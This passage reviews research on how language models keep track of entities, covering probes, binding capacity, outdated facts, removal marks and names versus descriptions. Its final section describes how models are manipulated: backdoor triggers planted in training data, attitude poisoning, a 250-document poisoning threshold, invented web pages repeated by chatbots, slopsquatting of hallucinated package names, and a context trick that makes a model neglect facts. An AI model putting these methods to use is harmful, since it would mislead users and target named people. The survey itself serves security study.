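One way a referent could last is if the model's activations at later words still represented it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested how much of one character remains in a model's activations while the text describes the next. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each introducing eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patient or brave, and four sentences hint at it. For instance, one character watches raindrops run down windows and collects smooth stones from riverbeds. The researchers ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the activation vector from layer 45 of 64 at the end of each sentence.

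An ordinary probe would look for "patient" in the same direction everywhere. A model might instead use one direction for "this character is patient" and another for "the previous character was patient". Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe that can learn several directions for the same trait. It has four linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets at a given position:

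```
prediction for character e at position t = softmax( Σ_k α(e, t, k) · z(k, t) )
```

Here z(k, t) is slot k's scores for the 15 traits, α(e, t, k) is the router's weight for that slot, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The researchers didn't assign roles to the slots, but after training, one slot had specialized in the character the text was currently describing and another in the character described just before. The correlation between the weights of these two slots was only 0.11, so the model keeps information about the two characters in nearly separate directions, and a single vector can contain both.

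The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except that the first character's trait stayed readable deep into the text. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% for a probe with one slot, 47.0% with two slots, and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar gain from a second slot. In conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the traits of the user's characters stayed readable slightly longer.

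Patching showed that the model makes little use of the information about a character's trait in the activations at later sentences. The researchers gave the model lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and had it report whether anyone was tall. They then took a list in which Alice was funny and copied in activations from a list in which she was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence moved the answer towards "yes", but copying those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although they also contain Alice's trait. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

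The model does use the information about Alice in Bob's sentence to relate neighboring characters to each other. When the model was asked who came after Alice, patching Bob's sentence changed the answer, apparently because the model finds Bob by looking for the character whose predecessor was Alice. Changing this information also made the model more likely to report that two neighboring characters had opposite traits. For a direct question about Alice, the model goes back to the words in Alice's own sentence, as the look-up view predicts.

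### Two facts on one word

Some sentences make it hard for a model to rely on the words that name an entity. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on texts like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Both names come before "food", so the model can't attach "food" to either name when it reads them. It has to store the facts that Alice prepares food and Bob consumes it at "food" or just after.

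Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often gave the wrong object. A model could score up to 75% by storing one of the two facts about each object and guessing the other, so scores up to that level don't count as success. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when the text stated the four facts in separate sentences, so the difficulty came from the shared word.

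It isn't clear how the two frontier models did it. They might store both facts on one word or spread them over neighboring words. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that reasons first could rewrite the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", which gives each fact its own place.

### How many pairs a model can keep apart

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entities a model can handle before it loses track of which fact belongs to which. Their texts list K entities, each with a one-word task, and then ask for the task of one of them. They summarize each model by its K50, the number of pairs at which its recall has fallen halfway from its own best level to chance:

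```
r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)        K50 is the K at which r(K) = 1/2
```

p(K) is the model's accuracy with K pairs and b is the accuracy of guessing, 0.04. A model that gets 96% right with a single pair therefore reaches its K50 when its accuracy drops to 50%.

For 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K50 grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size would multiply its capacity by about 1.8. The exponent's 95% interval is wide, from 0.67 to 1.25, because the models came from only four families.

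A coarser measurement on models of up to 12 billion parameters shows that this formula should not be extended to larger models. The measurement is the smallest number of pairs, among those tested, at which recall falls below the halfway point. In the Pythia models, it was 3 at 410 million parameters and only 4 at 12 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 at half a billion parameters to 24, the highest value the test allowed, at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer models. At 3 billion parameters or fewer, the continuous measurements showed no effect of recipe after controlling for size, but only three of those 11 models were newer.

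Unrelated text also reduces recall. With eight pairs, the median accuracy across eight of the models was 0.54 when the question came immediately and 0.20 after 256 tokens of filler, about one long paragraph. A model that remembered the eight tasks but not who had which would score 0.125 by guessing, so by then the pairings were hardly usable.

The models may still have had the pairings but failed to retrieve them. Accuracy depends on the chance that the model still has the information multiplied by the chance that it can reach it, and Ravulapalli and Chadha show that any recall curve could come entirely from either one. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) provides some evidence about which is responsible, from 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the N-back task, a model reads a series of letters and compares the current one with the letter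 N places earlier. Making attention focus more sharply on the right place hardly helped, while suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly all cases. The models could locate the right letter, but the other letters interfered when they used it.

### How people compare

People also lose track when a story gives them more to follow. Drożdż and Heilbron gave their stories about tidying a room to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one. Their accuracy at naming an object's location fell from 87.2% for stories with one object in one place to 65.0% for stories with three objects and several moves. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between objects from early and late in the story, so the extra length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

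The smaller models also did worse on more complicated stories. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did not, even on four-object stories that the researchers considered too demanding for the human participants. But the stories are built from templates, run only a few sentences, and contain far fewer entities than the lists that cause trouble for models, so the results show only that a referent lasts well in a capable model when there are few other entities.

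### When a new fact replaces an old one

Earlier facts about an entity often interfere most with recalling its current state. If Ana paints her blue boat green and then red, all three colors remain in the context, and only the order of the sentences indicates which one is current.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" followed later by "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. Telling the models to forget the earlier values made little difference, and errors then clustered around that instruction. In comparable experiments with people, accuracy levels off because people can detach an outdated value from its category. *LLMs Remember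 First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that older information causes more of the interference in models, whereas people typically forget older associations more readily than new ones.

A fake exchange in the middle of the stream did help. In it, the model appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier values, which made it treat them as part of a finished task. An attacker who controls part of the context might use the same trick to make a model neglect facts that still matter.

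The strongest models no longer have trouble with simple replacements. In Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o gave an outdated value on 32 of 36 prompts with 256 old values, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Longer chains of changes are still difficult. Given logs of 2,048 operations in which each change could depend on earlier ones, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and another nine of its responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given only the current state.

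Guo and colleagues also examined two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, when they gave an old value. Linear probes on the final layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, so the right answer was available but the models didn't select it. In Qwen, attention favored the old values more strongly on failures than on correct answers. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families. This seems to conflict with Gong, who found little benefit from sharpening attention, but the tasks differ. The N-back task requires finding a position in a series, while the update task requires identifying which of several values is still valid.

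Mentioning an old value again can lead a model to use it, even if the sentence rejects it. Some of the dialogues include a remark that a learning style was an earlier choice and is "no longer current". Moving this remark closer to the question, without changing its wording, raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. With a small model, a correction that repeats the old claim just before the question can lead to more outdated answers than one placed earlier.

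### How a model marks something as removed

Sometimes the text removes an entity without replacing it. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model needs some mark that keeps the jar out of later answers. Tang and colleagues looked for this mark in the box task, mainly in CodeLlama-13B.

They first compared the model's scores for possible next words with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though less, when the question was about a box other than the one it had left. This suggested that the mark applies to the object in general as well as to its place in a particular box.

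To find the mark, the researchers trained 700 probes, one for each combination of 100 objects and seven boxes. Each probe classified its object as in the box, removed from it, or never there. In early layers, the probes detected a removal at both the object word and the box number in the removal sentence. They were more accurate at the box number, which would be the better place for a mark because the model has by then processed which box the sentence is about.

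However, the model doesn't use the removal signal at the box number. When the researchers erased the signal at the object word, the model included the removed object in its answer again. Erasing or reversing the signal at the box number didn't have this effect, and neither did strengthening the opposite signal, that the object was present. Llama-3.1-70B also relied on the signal at the object word.

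This mark is too general because of its position. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before "Box 2", so the vector at "jar" can't reflect which box the instruction names. All the texts in the study put the object before the box. The mark might be more specific after "From Box 2, remove the jar", but the experiments don't test that.

### Three failures that follow from the mark

In the original box task a general mark does no harm, because each object appears in only one box. If the jar has left Box 2, it isn't in any other box unless the text puts it there. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of text in which a general mark should produce wrong answers, with 300 examples of each:

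- Empty removal: the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3.
- Two of a kind: there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the pill from Box 0. The pill in Box 3 should stay.
- Return: the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The peach should be in Box 0.

The failure rate in the table is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the mark at the object word, in whichever single layer worked best, brought the object back.

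| Text | Failure rate, CodeLlama-13B | Failure rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Repair rate, CodeLlama-13B | Repair rate, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty removal | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Two of a kind | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Return | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The empty removals have the highest failure rates, but they are also the least clear cases, because "Remove the hat from Box 0" presupposes that Box 0 contains a hat. A human reader might decide that the writer had confused the boxes and take the hat out of Box 3. The two pills are a better test, since the instruction makes sense and applies to only one of them. Llama-3.1-70B still lost the other pill in about a quarter of the texts. This resembles models' trouble telling two dogs apart.

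The 70B model almost never failed when the object came back, so a later mention can override the mark. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the mark repaired only 24% of these failures. Tang and colleagues argue that the rate is low because the model also has to work out which instruction came last, and erasing the mark doesn't help with that. The 70B model's 50% repair rate on these texts means very little because it comes from only about three failures.

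Cancelling the mark gives good evidence that the mark causes many of the errors, but it isn't a practical fix. The researchers cancelled it only where they already knew the model had wrongly left something out. Cancelling it everywhere would also bring back objects that the text really did remove.

If the same mark applies to people, an instruction to take one Maria Lopez off the London guest list could make a model leave a different Maria Lopez off the Paris list. The experiments cover only objects in boxes and models well behind the current frontier, so this possibility still needs testing.

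### Removing a topic by forbidding it

A user can also try to remove something by telling the model not to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) examines what remains in the activations when the model obeys. It compares replies in which Llama-3.1-8B avoided the forbidden concept with replies to similar prompts that never mentioned the concept.

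Probes on the last token detected the forbidden concept more strongly than they did in the comparison prompts. The difference was largest in layer 3, at 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrank in deeper layers, whereas a concept that the prompt simply mentioned stayed readable there. Averaging the vectors of all tokens gave a larger difference that lasted through nearly all layers. But that average seems to include the words of the instruction, which name the concept, so it is weak evidence about whether the model carries the concept forward. The last-token results suggest that the model reduces the concept's influence by the time it writes the next word, even though the concept remains in the vectors of the instruction.

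### In what sense referents are durable

The evidence supports calling discourse referents durable in the sense that they are hard to erase. When Qwen answered with an old value, the current one was still readable, and a removed object returned to the answer as soon as the researchers cancelled its mark. There is much weaker evidence that a model will reliably find a referent and use its latest state, especially for small models and for texts with many similar entities or long chains of changes.

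This makes a planted claim difficult to exploit and difficult to undo. If someone slips a false statement about a company into a long document, a model may not use it, because other statements about the company may influence the model more. Adding a retraction may not stop the model from using the false statement, and may even make a small model more likely to use it. Removing the statement before the model reads the text is safer.

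## Whether a name holds better than a description

The entities in most of these experiments had a name or a label such as "Box 2", so the results don't show how much the label contributed. A text could introduce the same person as "Ana", "the nurse" or "a nurse". If a name makes a referent easier to find later, a false claim about a named company should have more influence than the same claim about "a company".

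### Names under negation

In "Ben does not trust Ana. She is rude," the word "she" can refer to Ana, although her name is inside a negated sentence. In "Ben does not have a nurse. She is rude," it can't refer to a nurse. As Burchardt, Walter and colleagues (2003) explain in *Proper Names*, discourse representation theory accounts for this by putting the referent of a name in the outermost box, wherever the name occurs. For the first text, the result looks like this:

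```
+----------------------------------+
|  x   y   u                       |
|----------------------------------|
|  Ben(x)    Ana(y)                |
|        +----------------------+  |
|  NOT   |  trusts(x, y)        |  |
|        +----------------------+  |
|  rude(u)    u = y                |
+----------------------------------+
```

The negated box contains only the condition about trusting. Ana's referent, y, is outside it, so u, the referent for "she", can link to y. The same rule covers names after "if", "or" and "every", as in "Every man likes Mary. She is kind."

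This gives a name an advantage over "a nurse" but not over "the nurse". "Ben does not trust the nurse. She is rude" is just as acceptable, because "the nurse" presupposes that there is a nurse, and presuppositions usually survive negation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Maier's *Proper names as rigid presuppositions* also treats names as presuppositions, but distinguishes them from descriptions. "The nurse might have been a man" can mean that somebody else might have had the job, whereas "Ana might have been a man" can only be about Ana. Maier therefore divides the representation into two layers, one for who the text is about and one for what is said about them. The content of a name normally goes into the first layer, and the content of a description into the second.

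Some names don't introduce a referent in the outermost box. Maier discusses the sentence "If presidents were elected by alphabetical order, Aaron Aardvark might have been president." The sentence doesn't require anyone named Aaron Aardvark to exist, and "He lives in Ohio" couldn't follow it. A referent named only inside a supposition can therefore be as short-lived as one introduced by "a nurse".

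### Names that pass between people

So far this concerns a single text. Kamp has also developed a theory of what happens when a name passes from one person to another. Kamp (2022), in *The links of causal chains*, proposes that people have an "entity representation" for each thing they know about, with three parts:

- a discourse referent, which the person's beliefs and wishes about the thing can share
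- a description, which includes what kind of thing it is and any name it has
- a set of anchors, which record how the person came into contact with the thing

An anchor can record that the person saw or heard the thing itself, or only that somebody else referred to it. Suppose a speaker mentions a story by Gogol to a listener who has never heard of him. The listener can open a new representation whose only anchor is, in effect, "whoever the speaker meant by 'Gogol'". That is enough for the listener to have thoughts about Gogol. A listener who already knows of Gogol adds another anchor to an existing representation. Over time these links form a network that connects everyone who uses the name, through other speakers and texts, to the people who first gave it to Gogol.

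A name isn't necessary for such a link. Kamp's mother always referred to the apartment in Charlottenburg where she spent her early childhood with phrases such as "our apartment". Kamp formed a representation of it that lasted for decades, without a name or even an address. A shared name can also cause mistakes. If two friends each know a different Julia, one may hear a fact about the other's Julia and add it to the representation of their own, which then has anchors to two people. This can't happen with a name that is new to the listener.

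On this theory, a name seems to help mainly across texts rather than within one. "Gogol" can connect a sentence in one document to sentences in thousands of others, and a model learns about Gogol from such a collection. A false claim about a named person can therefore attach to what the model learns about that person elsewhere. A claim about "the nurse" can't, because the phrase means little outside its own story.

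Fictional names work in much the same way. Kamp (2021), in *Sharing real and fictional reference*, points out that a parent and a three-year-old can talk about Santa without difficulty, although only the child thinks Santa is real. The difference is where the information is stored. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* stores a representation of Frodo in a separate compartment for the book, with a dummy anchor that connects it to nothing in the world. The reader can also make a duplicate outside the compartment, for thoughts such as "Frodo is Tolkien's best character". The duplicate has the same name but represents a fictional character, which belongs to the real world, rather than a hobbit.

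A model that kept such compartments could process any number of invented stories about a real company without believing them. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents didn't do this reliably, because labeling the documents as false hardly weakened its belief in plausible claims.

### How people read names and roles

Readers seem to find a named character more easily than one described by role. *The advantage for name-designated characters during reading* (Peracchi, 2004) describes an experiment by Sanford, Moar and Garrod (1988). Participants read that Claire was taking shorthand and that the manager was dictating a letter, in either order. After a sentence about the time of day, they read that "he" or "she" was beginning to feel hungry. They read this last sentence faster when the pronoun referred to Claire, whether or not the text had mentioned her first. The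 sentence contained only a pronoun, so repetition of her name can't explain the difference.

The name may not be the only cause, though. "Claire" indicates that the character is a woman, while "the manager" doesn't indicate gender, so "she" fits Claire better than "he" fits the manager. Readers may also take a named character to be the main one, because writers usually name their main characters.

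Peracchi ran four reading-time experiments to test whether the advantage holds in longer passages. The experiments varied which character came first, how often the text mentioned each one, what it added about the character known only by a title, and how recently it had mentioned either one. Readers returned to the named character faster in every condition except when the text mentioned the character with the title most often. The advantage then disappeared, so repetition can apparently make up for the lack of a name.

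The explanation Peracchi favors resembles the look-up view. On this account, the words being read send a signal to everything in memory, and the signal retrieves whatever shares the most features with those words, whether or not it helps the reader. Attention in a transformer also compares one query with many keys. So even in people, the advantage of names doesn't show that readers keep a better record of a named character, because the character may just be easier to find.

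A job title may also lead readers to track a role instead of a person. In a study by Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, published in August 2026, about 300 American adults read stories in which one person sometimes replaced another halfway through. Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work* describes the study. In one story, a truck is blocking a car, and the car's driver complains to a postal worker or a customer. The table shows the average reading time for the last few words, across three such stories.

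| Who is there at the end | Reading time |
|---|---|
| The same customer as before | 1,328 ms |
| A different postal worker | 1,352 ms |
| A different customer | 1,566 ms |

Readers slowed down when one customer replaced another, but hardly at all when one postal worker replaced another. "Customer" is a description too, so the study compares jobs with other descriptions, not with names. Still, it suggests that a reader could easily take two nurses in a story for the same person, which would be harder if the text called them Ana and Eva.

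Names can also slow readers down. Gordon, Grosz and Gilliom (1993) timed people reading short texts sentence by sentence and found the "repeated-name penalty". After "Ana bought a boat", for example, people would read "Ana painted it blue" more slowly than "She painted it blue". *Pronouns, Passives, and Discourse Coherence* reports that the penalty applies when the name is the grammatical subject, whether that person is acting or being acted on. The experiments build on centering theory, which proposes that one entity connects each sentence to the one before, and that writers should refer to it with a pronoun.

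The penalty is consistent with the result about Claire, because it concerns later mentions of a character, while the Claire experiment varied how the text introduced one. Together they suggest that a text is easiest to follow if it introduces a person by name and then uses pronouns. They don't imply that repeating a name makes the person harder to remember.

### Names and descriptions in models

A repeated name could help a model even where it slows a human reader. The lexical mechanism finds a fact by matching the word in the question with the same word in the text, and a name usually matches only one entity. Known-entity features also help with famous names by letting the model retrieve what it learned in training.

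But a description can also be unique. If a story has only one nurse, "the nurse" identifies her as well as "Ana" does. If it has two Anas, the name is no better than "a dog" in a text with two dogs. The results on lettered boxes and on objects with made-up names also suggest that the label itself has little effect.

Context can also change what a familiar word represents. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) assigned common words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the points of a square grid. Without showing a model the grid, they gave it long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. With enough context, the model's activations for the words suddenly rearranged to match the grid, so that neighboring words had nearby activations even if their ordinary meanings were unrelated.

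For words that already have a strong order, however, such as the days of the week, the order learned in training remained dominant, although the new arrangement still appeared in the activations. If names behave the same way, a text should be able to give "Ana" almost any role, while a famous name would keep many of its old associations alongside the new ones. But Park and colleagues didn't test names of people or companies, and a sequence of words is very different from a story.

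Betley and colleagues (December 2025) showed that a model can also identify a known person without being given the name. They fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and did not identify Hitler by itself. Together, they led the model to take on Hitler's persona and behave badly on unrelated subjects.

This is good evidence that a model can retrieve stored knowledge without being given a name. It is weaker evidence that names don't matter, because the model had already learned about Hitler from documents that used his name, and the name may have connected those facts. The experiment also changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether a list of details in a prompt would create or retrieve a referent in the same way.

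### An experiment that would compare them directly

There seems to be no published experiment that gives a language model the same facts under a name, a description and an invented label, and then compares how well the facts last. The parts of such an experiment already exist. Each text could give several people one fact each, for example the color of a key, and refer to them in one of four ways:

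- a famous name, such as "Napoleon"
- an invented name, such as "Oswin Tarrel"
- a role, such as "the nurse"
- a made-up word, such as "the pothlard"

The labels would need to have the same number of tokens and be equally distinct from one another. Otherwise, "the nurse" and "the doctor" might be harder to keep apart than two names because their meanings are closer. The texts should also mention each person equally often, since repetition removed the advantage of names for human readers.

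The experimenters could measure recall under load by adding people and filler until the model starts to mix up the keys. The K50 measure would give one number for each kind of label. Half of the questions should repeat the label, and the rest should refer to the person in another way, such as "the one who arrived late". If names did better only when the question repeated them, the advantage would come from matching words.

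Next, a probe could read the color of the key from the middle layers at the person's latest mention, before any question. The experimenters would also take pairs of texts that differ only in the color, copy the activations at that mention from one text into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. A larger effect for names than for descriptions would suggest that the model stores more information about the person at a name. If recall was better for names but the probe and the patch showed no difference, names would only be easier to look up.

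Only the stored-knowledge view predicts a difference between famous and invented names for facts that the text states. For an invented name compared with "the nurse", the three views predict:

| View | Invented name compared with "the nurse" |
|---|---|
| Record | No difference |
| Look-up | No difference if both labels are unique and the question repeats them |
| Stored knowledge | Little difference, except for what the role implies |

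None of the three predicts that an invented name will do better than an equally distinct description. If the name did do better, even when the question didn't repeat it, models would have learned to treat names as special in themselves, perhaps because the people writers name are usually the ones they mention again.

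## How names have been used to manipulate models

Published work describes four ways to use a name to manipulate a model or the people who rely on it. An attacker can train a model to react to the name, publish web pages about something that doesn't exist, register a software package under a name that models tend to invent, or take over a name that agent software uses to find a tool. Training changes the model's weights, while web pages mostly work by entering the text a model reads before it answers. The last two methods depend on outside software that looks up a name as an exact string, so they may have little to do with how a model represents entities.

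### Training a model to react to a name

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. If the planted behavior appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, that word or phrase is called a backdoor trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used "James Bond" as a trigger for models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and "Apple iPhone" as a trigger that made a language model write negative sentences. The planted examples didn't contain the trigger phrase, so searching the training data for the name wouldn't have found them.

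Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that the effect spreads to tasks the attacker didn't poison. They trained models based on T5 on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks, plus 100 mislabeled examples that mention James Bond. A model with 3 billion parameters then classified 92.8% of negative texts containing "James Bond" as positive, across thirteen tasks that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. Even when all 100 planted examples had correct labels, the error rate on negative texts containing the name was 55.6%.

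Phrases other than a person's name also worked as triggers, including "Apple iPhone", the conference title "Empirical Methods in NLP", and the insulting description "this talentless actor". After the poisoning, the model treated this insult as a sign of a positive text.

The trigger in these experiments also seems to have been the words "James Bond" rather than the character, since the models reacted to the phrase in texts that had nothing to do with the spy. Wan and colleagues made these texts by automatically replacing other people's names in existing texts with the trigger. One of their examples, "Numerous recordings of James Bond's works are available", evidently comes from a passage about Chopin.

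Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned a model's training data so that the model answered questions about Joe Biden as if each one ended with an instruction to describe him negatively. They used Alpaca 7B, an early open model trained on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of these with poisoned ones raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

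They used 520 planted examples to compare two names with a topic that isn't a name. The last column shows how often text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the planted answers, answered negatively when the prompt explicitly told it to.

| Topic | Negative answers before poisoning | Negative answers after poisoning | text-davinci-003, told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
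| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because Alpaca's training data contained little about it, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. But the last column shows that Alpaca ended up about as negative on each topic as the model whose answers it was trained on. So a simpler explanation may be that the differences come from the planted answers, not from how hard it was to change what Alpaca had learned earlier.

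Abortion was also far from immune. When the planted answers were positive, the share of positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger increase than for either name. (Both names already got positive answers more than 80% of the time, so they had less room to rise.)

The planted attitudes are in the model's weights, and a prompt can do little to remove them. Asking Alpaca to answer accurately and avoid bias barely changed them.

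### Newer ways to plant an attitude

*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes an attack that makes a model negative about a particular person whenever he comes up. The paper calls this the most stealthy attack in the benchmark, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target has no odd phrase to search for. It describes the trigger as "the entity itself", but the test compares 60 prompts that name the person with 100 that don't mention him, so it can't distinguish a reaction to the person from a reaction to his name. Prompts that identify him only by his job or companies would be a better test.

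A model can also pick up an attitude from training data that doesn't mention the attitude's target. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted favorable attitudes towards Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom, using data they had filtered to remove references to the target. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as who its favorite leader is, and counted how often it named the target. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%. Models with the same training but no planted attitude scored 0%.

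None of the 11 defenses applied to the training data reliably stopped the attack, even when the defender knew how it worked. For Catholicism and Stalin, the poisoned models also favored closely related answers, such as "Christianity". These models had therefore learned something broader than a link to one word, unlike the models that reacted to "James Bond".

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a reasoning model that, after training on altered material about organic chemistry, mentioned NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, in its answers on other subjects. The same kind of attack also distorted a model's account of aromaticity, a chemical property. In both papers the name identifies what the attacker wants to promote, but it doesn't trigger the behavior.

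### 250 documents and a trigger that isn't a name

The best evidence on how much data it takes to poison a large model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The trigger was an arbitrary string rather than a name.

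The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The backdoor's success therefore depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. The same was true when the researchers planted a switch from English to German in a partly trained Pythia model. Strings that looked like the trigger didn't set off the switch, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning, including for backdoors that weaken a model's safeguards.

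For attitudes, Draganov and colleagues found instead that the share of poisoned examples mattered, rather than the number. Datasets with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were about as effective as datasets with 4,000 out of 10,000. One possible reason for the difference is that a rare string hardly ever occurs in clean text, so little counteracts what the model learns about it. Clean examples can dilute a general attitude because they also teach the model how to answer the same kinds of questions.

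If that is right, a well-known name would be harder to poison than a random string, because thousands of unpoisoned documents also contain it. Neither study tests this. The figure of 250 documents also applies only to teaching a model a simple automatic response, and changing what it believes about a company may take far more documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 for each false claim.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion interfaces, such as comment sections, make this feasible across the web. They developed a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and developers' later filters. Such an estimate is needed to work out how many of the planted documents a model will be trained on.

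### A disease and a contest that don't exist

Publishing false pages is easier than poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat them without any new training. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that they described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed). The preprints listed an author with a joke name and are no longer on the site that hosted them. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that the team also thanked Starfleet Academy in the preprints and stated there that the research was made up.

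Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a "rare condition" on April 13, 2024. Two weeks later the search service Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026). ChatGPT suggested bixonimania to users who had described only eyelid problems.

Copilot answered before the first preprint was online, so it had probably found the blog posts through a web search. If so, the effect came from the text it retrieved, not from its weights. ChatGPT's answers could have come from either a search or training on the same pages.

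An invented name helps this kind of hoax because a search for "bixonimania" could find only the hoax and pages that repeated it, and a model has no stored knowledge to contradict them. Without a search, a model might decline to answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for the unknown name Michael Batkin. Search results remove that protection because they appear to supply the missing facts.

The preprints' warnings may have had no effect because the chatbots never read them. A chatbot that relied on a blog post or a search summary wouldn't have seen the line saying the research was made up. So the case doesn't show that models ignore such warnings, although the experiments with documents marked as false suggest that they sometimes do.

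In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar with his own name. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes posting an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, which cited the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his claim to be a hot-dog-eating champion. Germain had heard that many people were already using this method.

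Gizmodo put the work at about 20 minutes and noted that almost nobody searches for the topic. That lack of interest probably mattered more than any name. Germain is a real person, and a search can find plenty about him, but his article was the only source on journalists who eat hot dogs. A user who asked about the subject didn't need to mention Germain or the contest.

The reports on both hoaxes include quotes from individual answers but not how often the chatbots gave them. The hoaxes show that a few false pages can be enough to mislead a chatbot when nothing else covers the subject. They are weak evidence about well-known subjects, which many accurate pages cover.

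### Software packages that models invent

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are pieces of ready-made code installed from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package has a unique name, and anyone with an email address can register an unused name. When a model writes code, its instructions sometimes include installing a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the name of such a package, so that users who follow the model's instructions install the attacker's code.

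Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent packages. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 16 models invented 19.7% of the packages they recommended, using 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

The names would be of little use to an attacker if models invented different ones every time. To check this, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, according to Socket, a software security company. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) reports that 43% of the names came up consistently in these runs.

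People also install packages whose names models invented. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", the wrong name for a real tool. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

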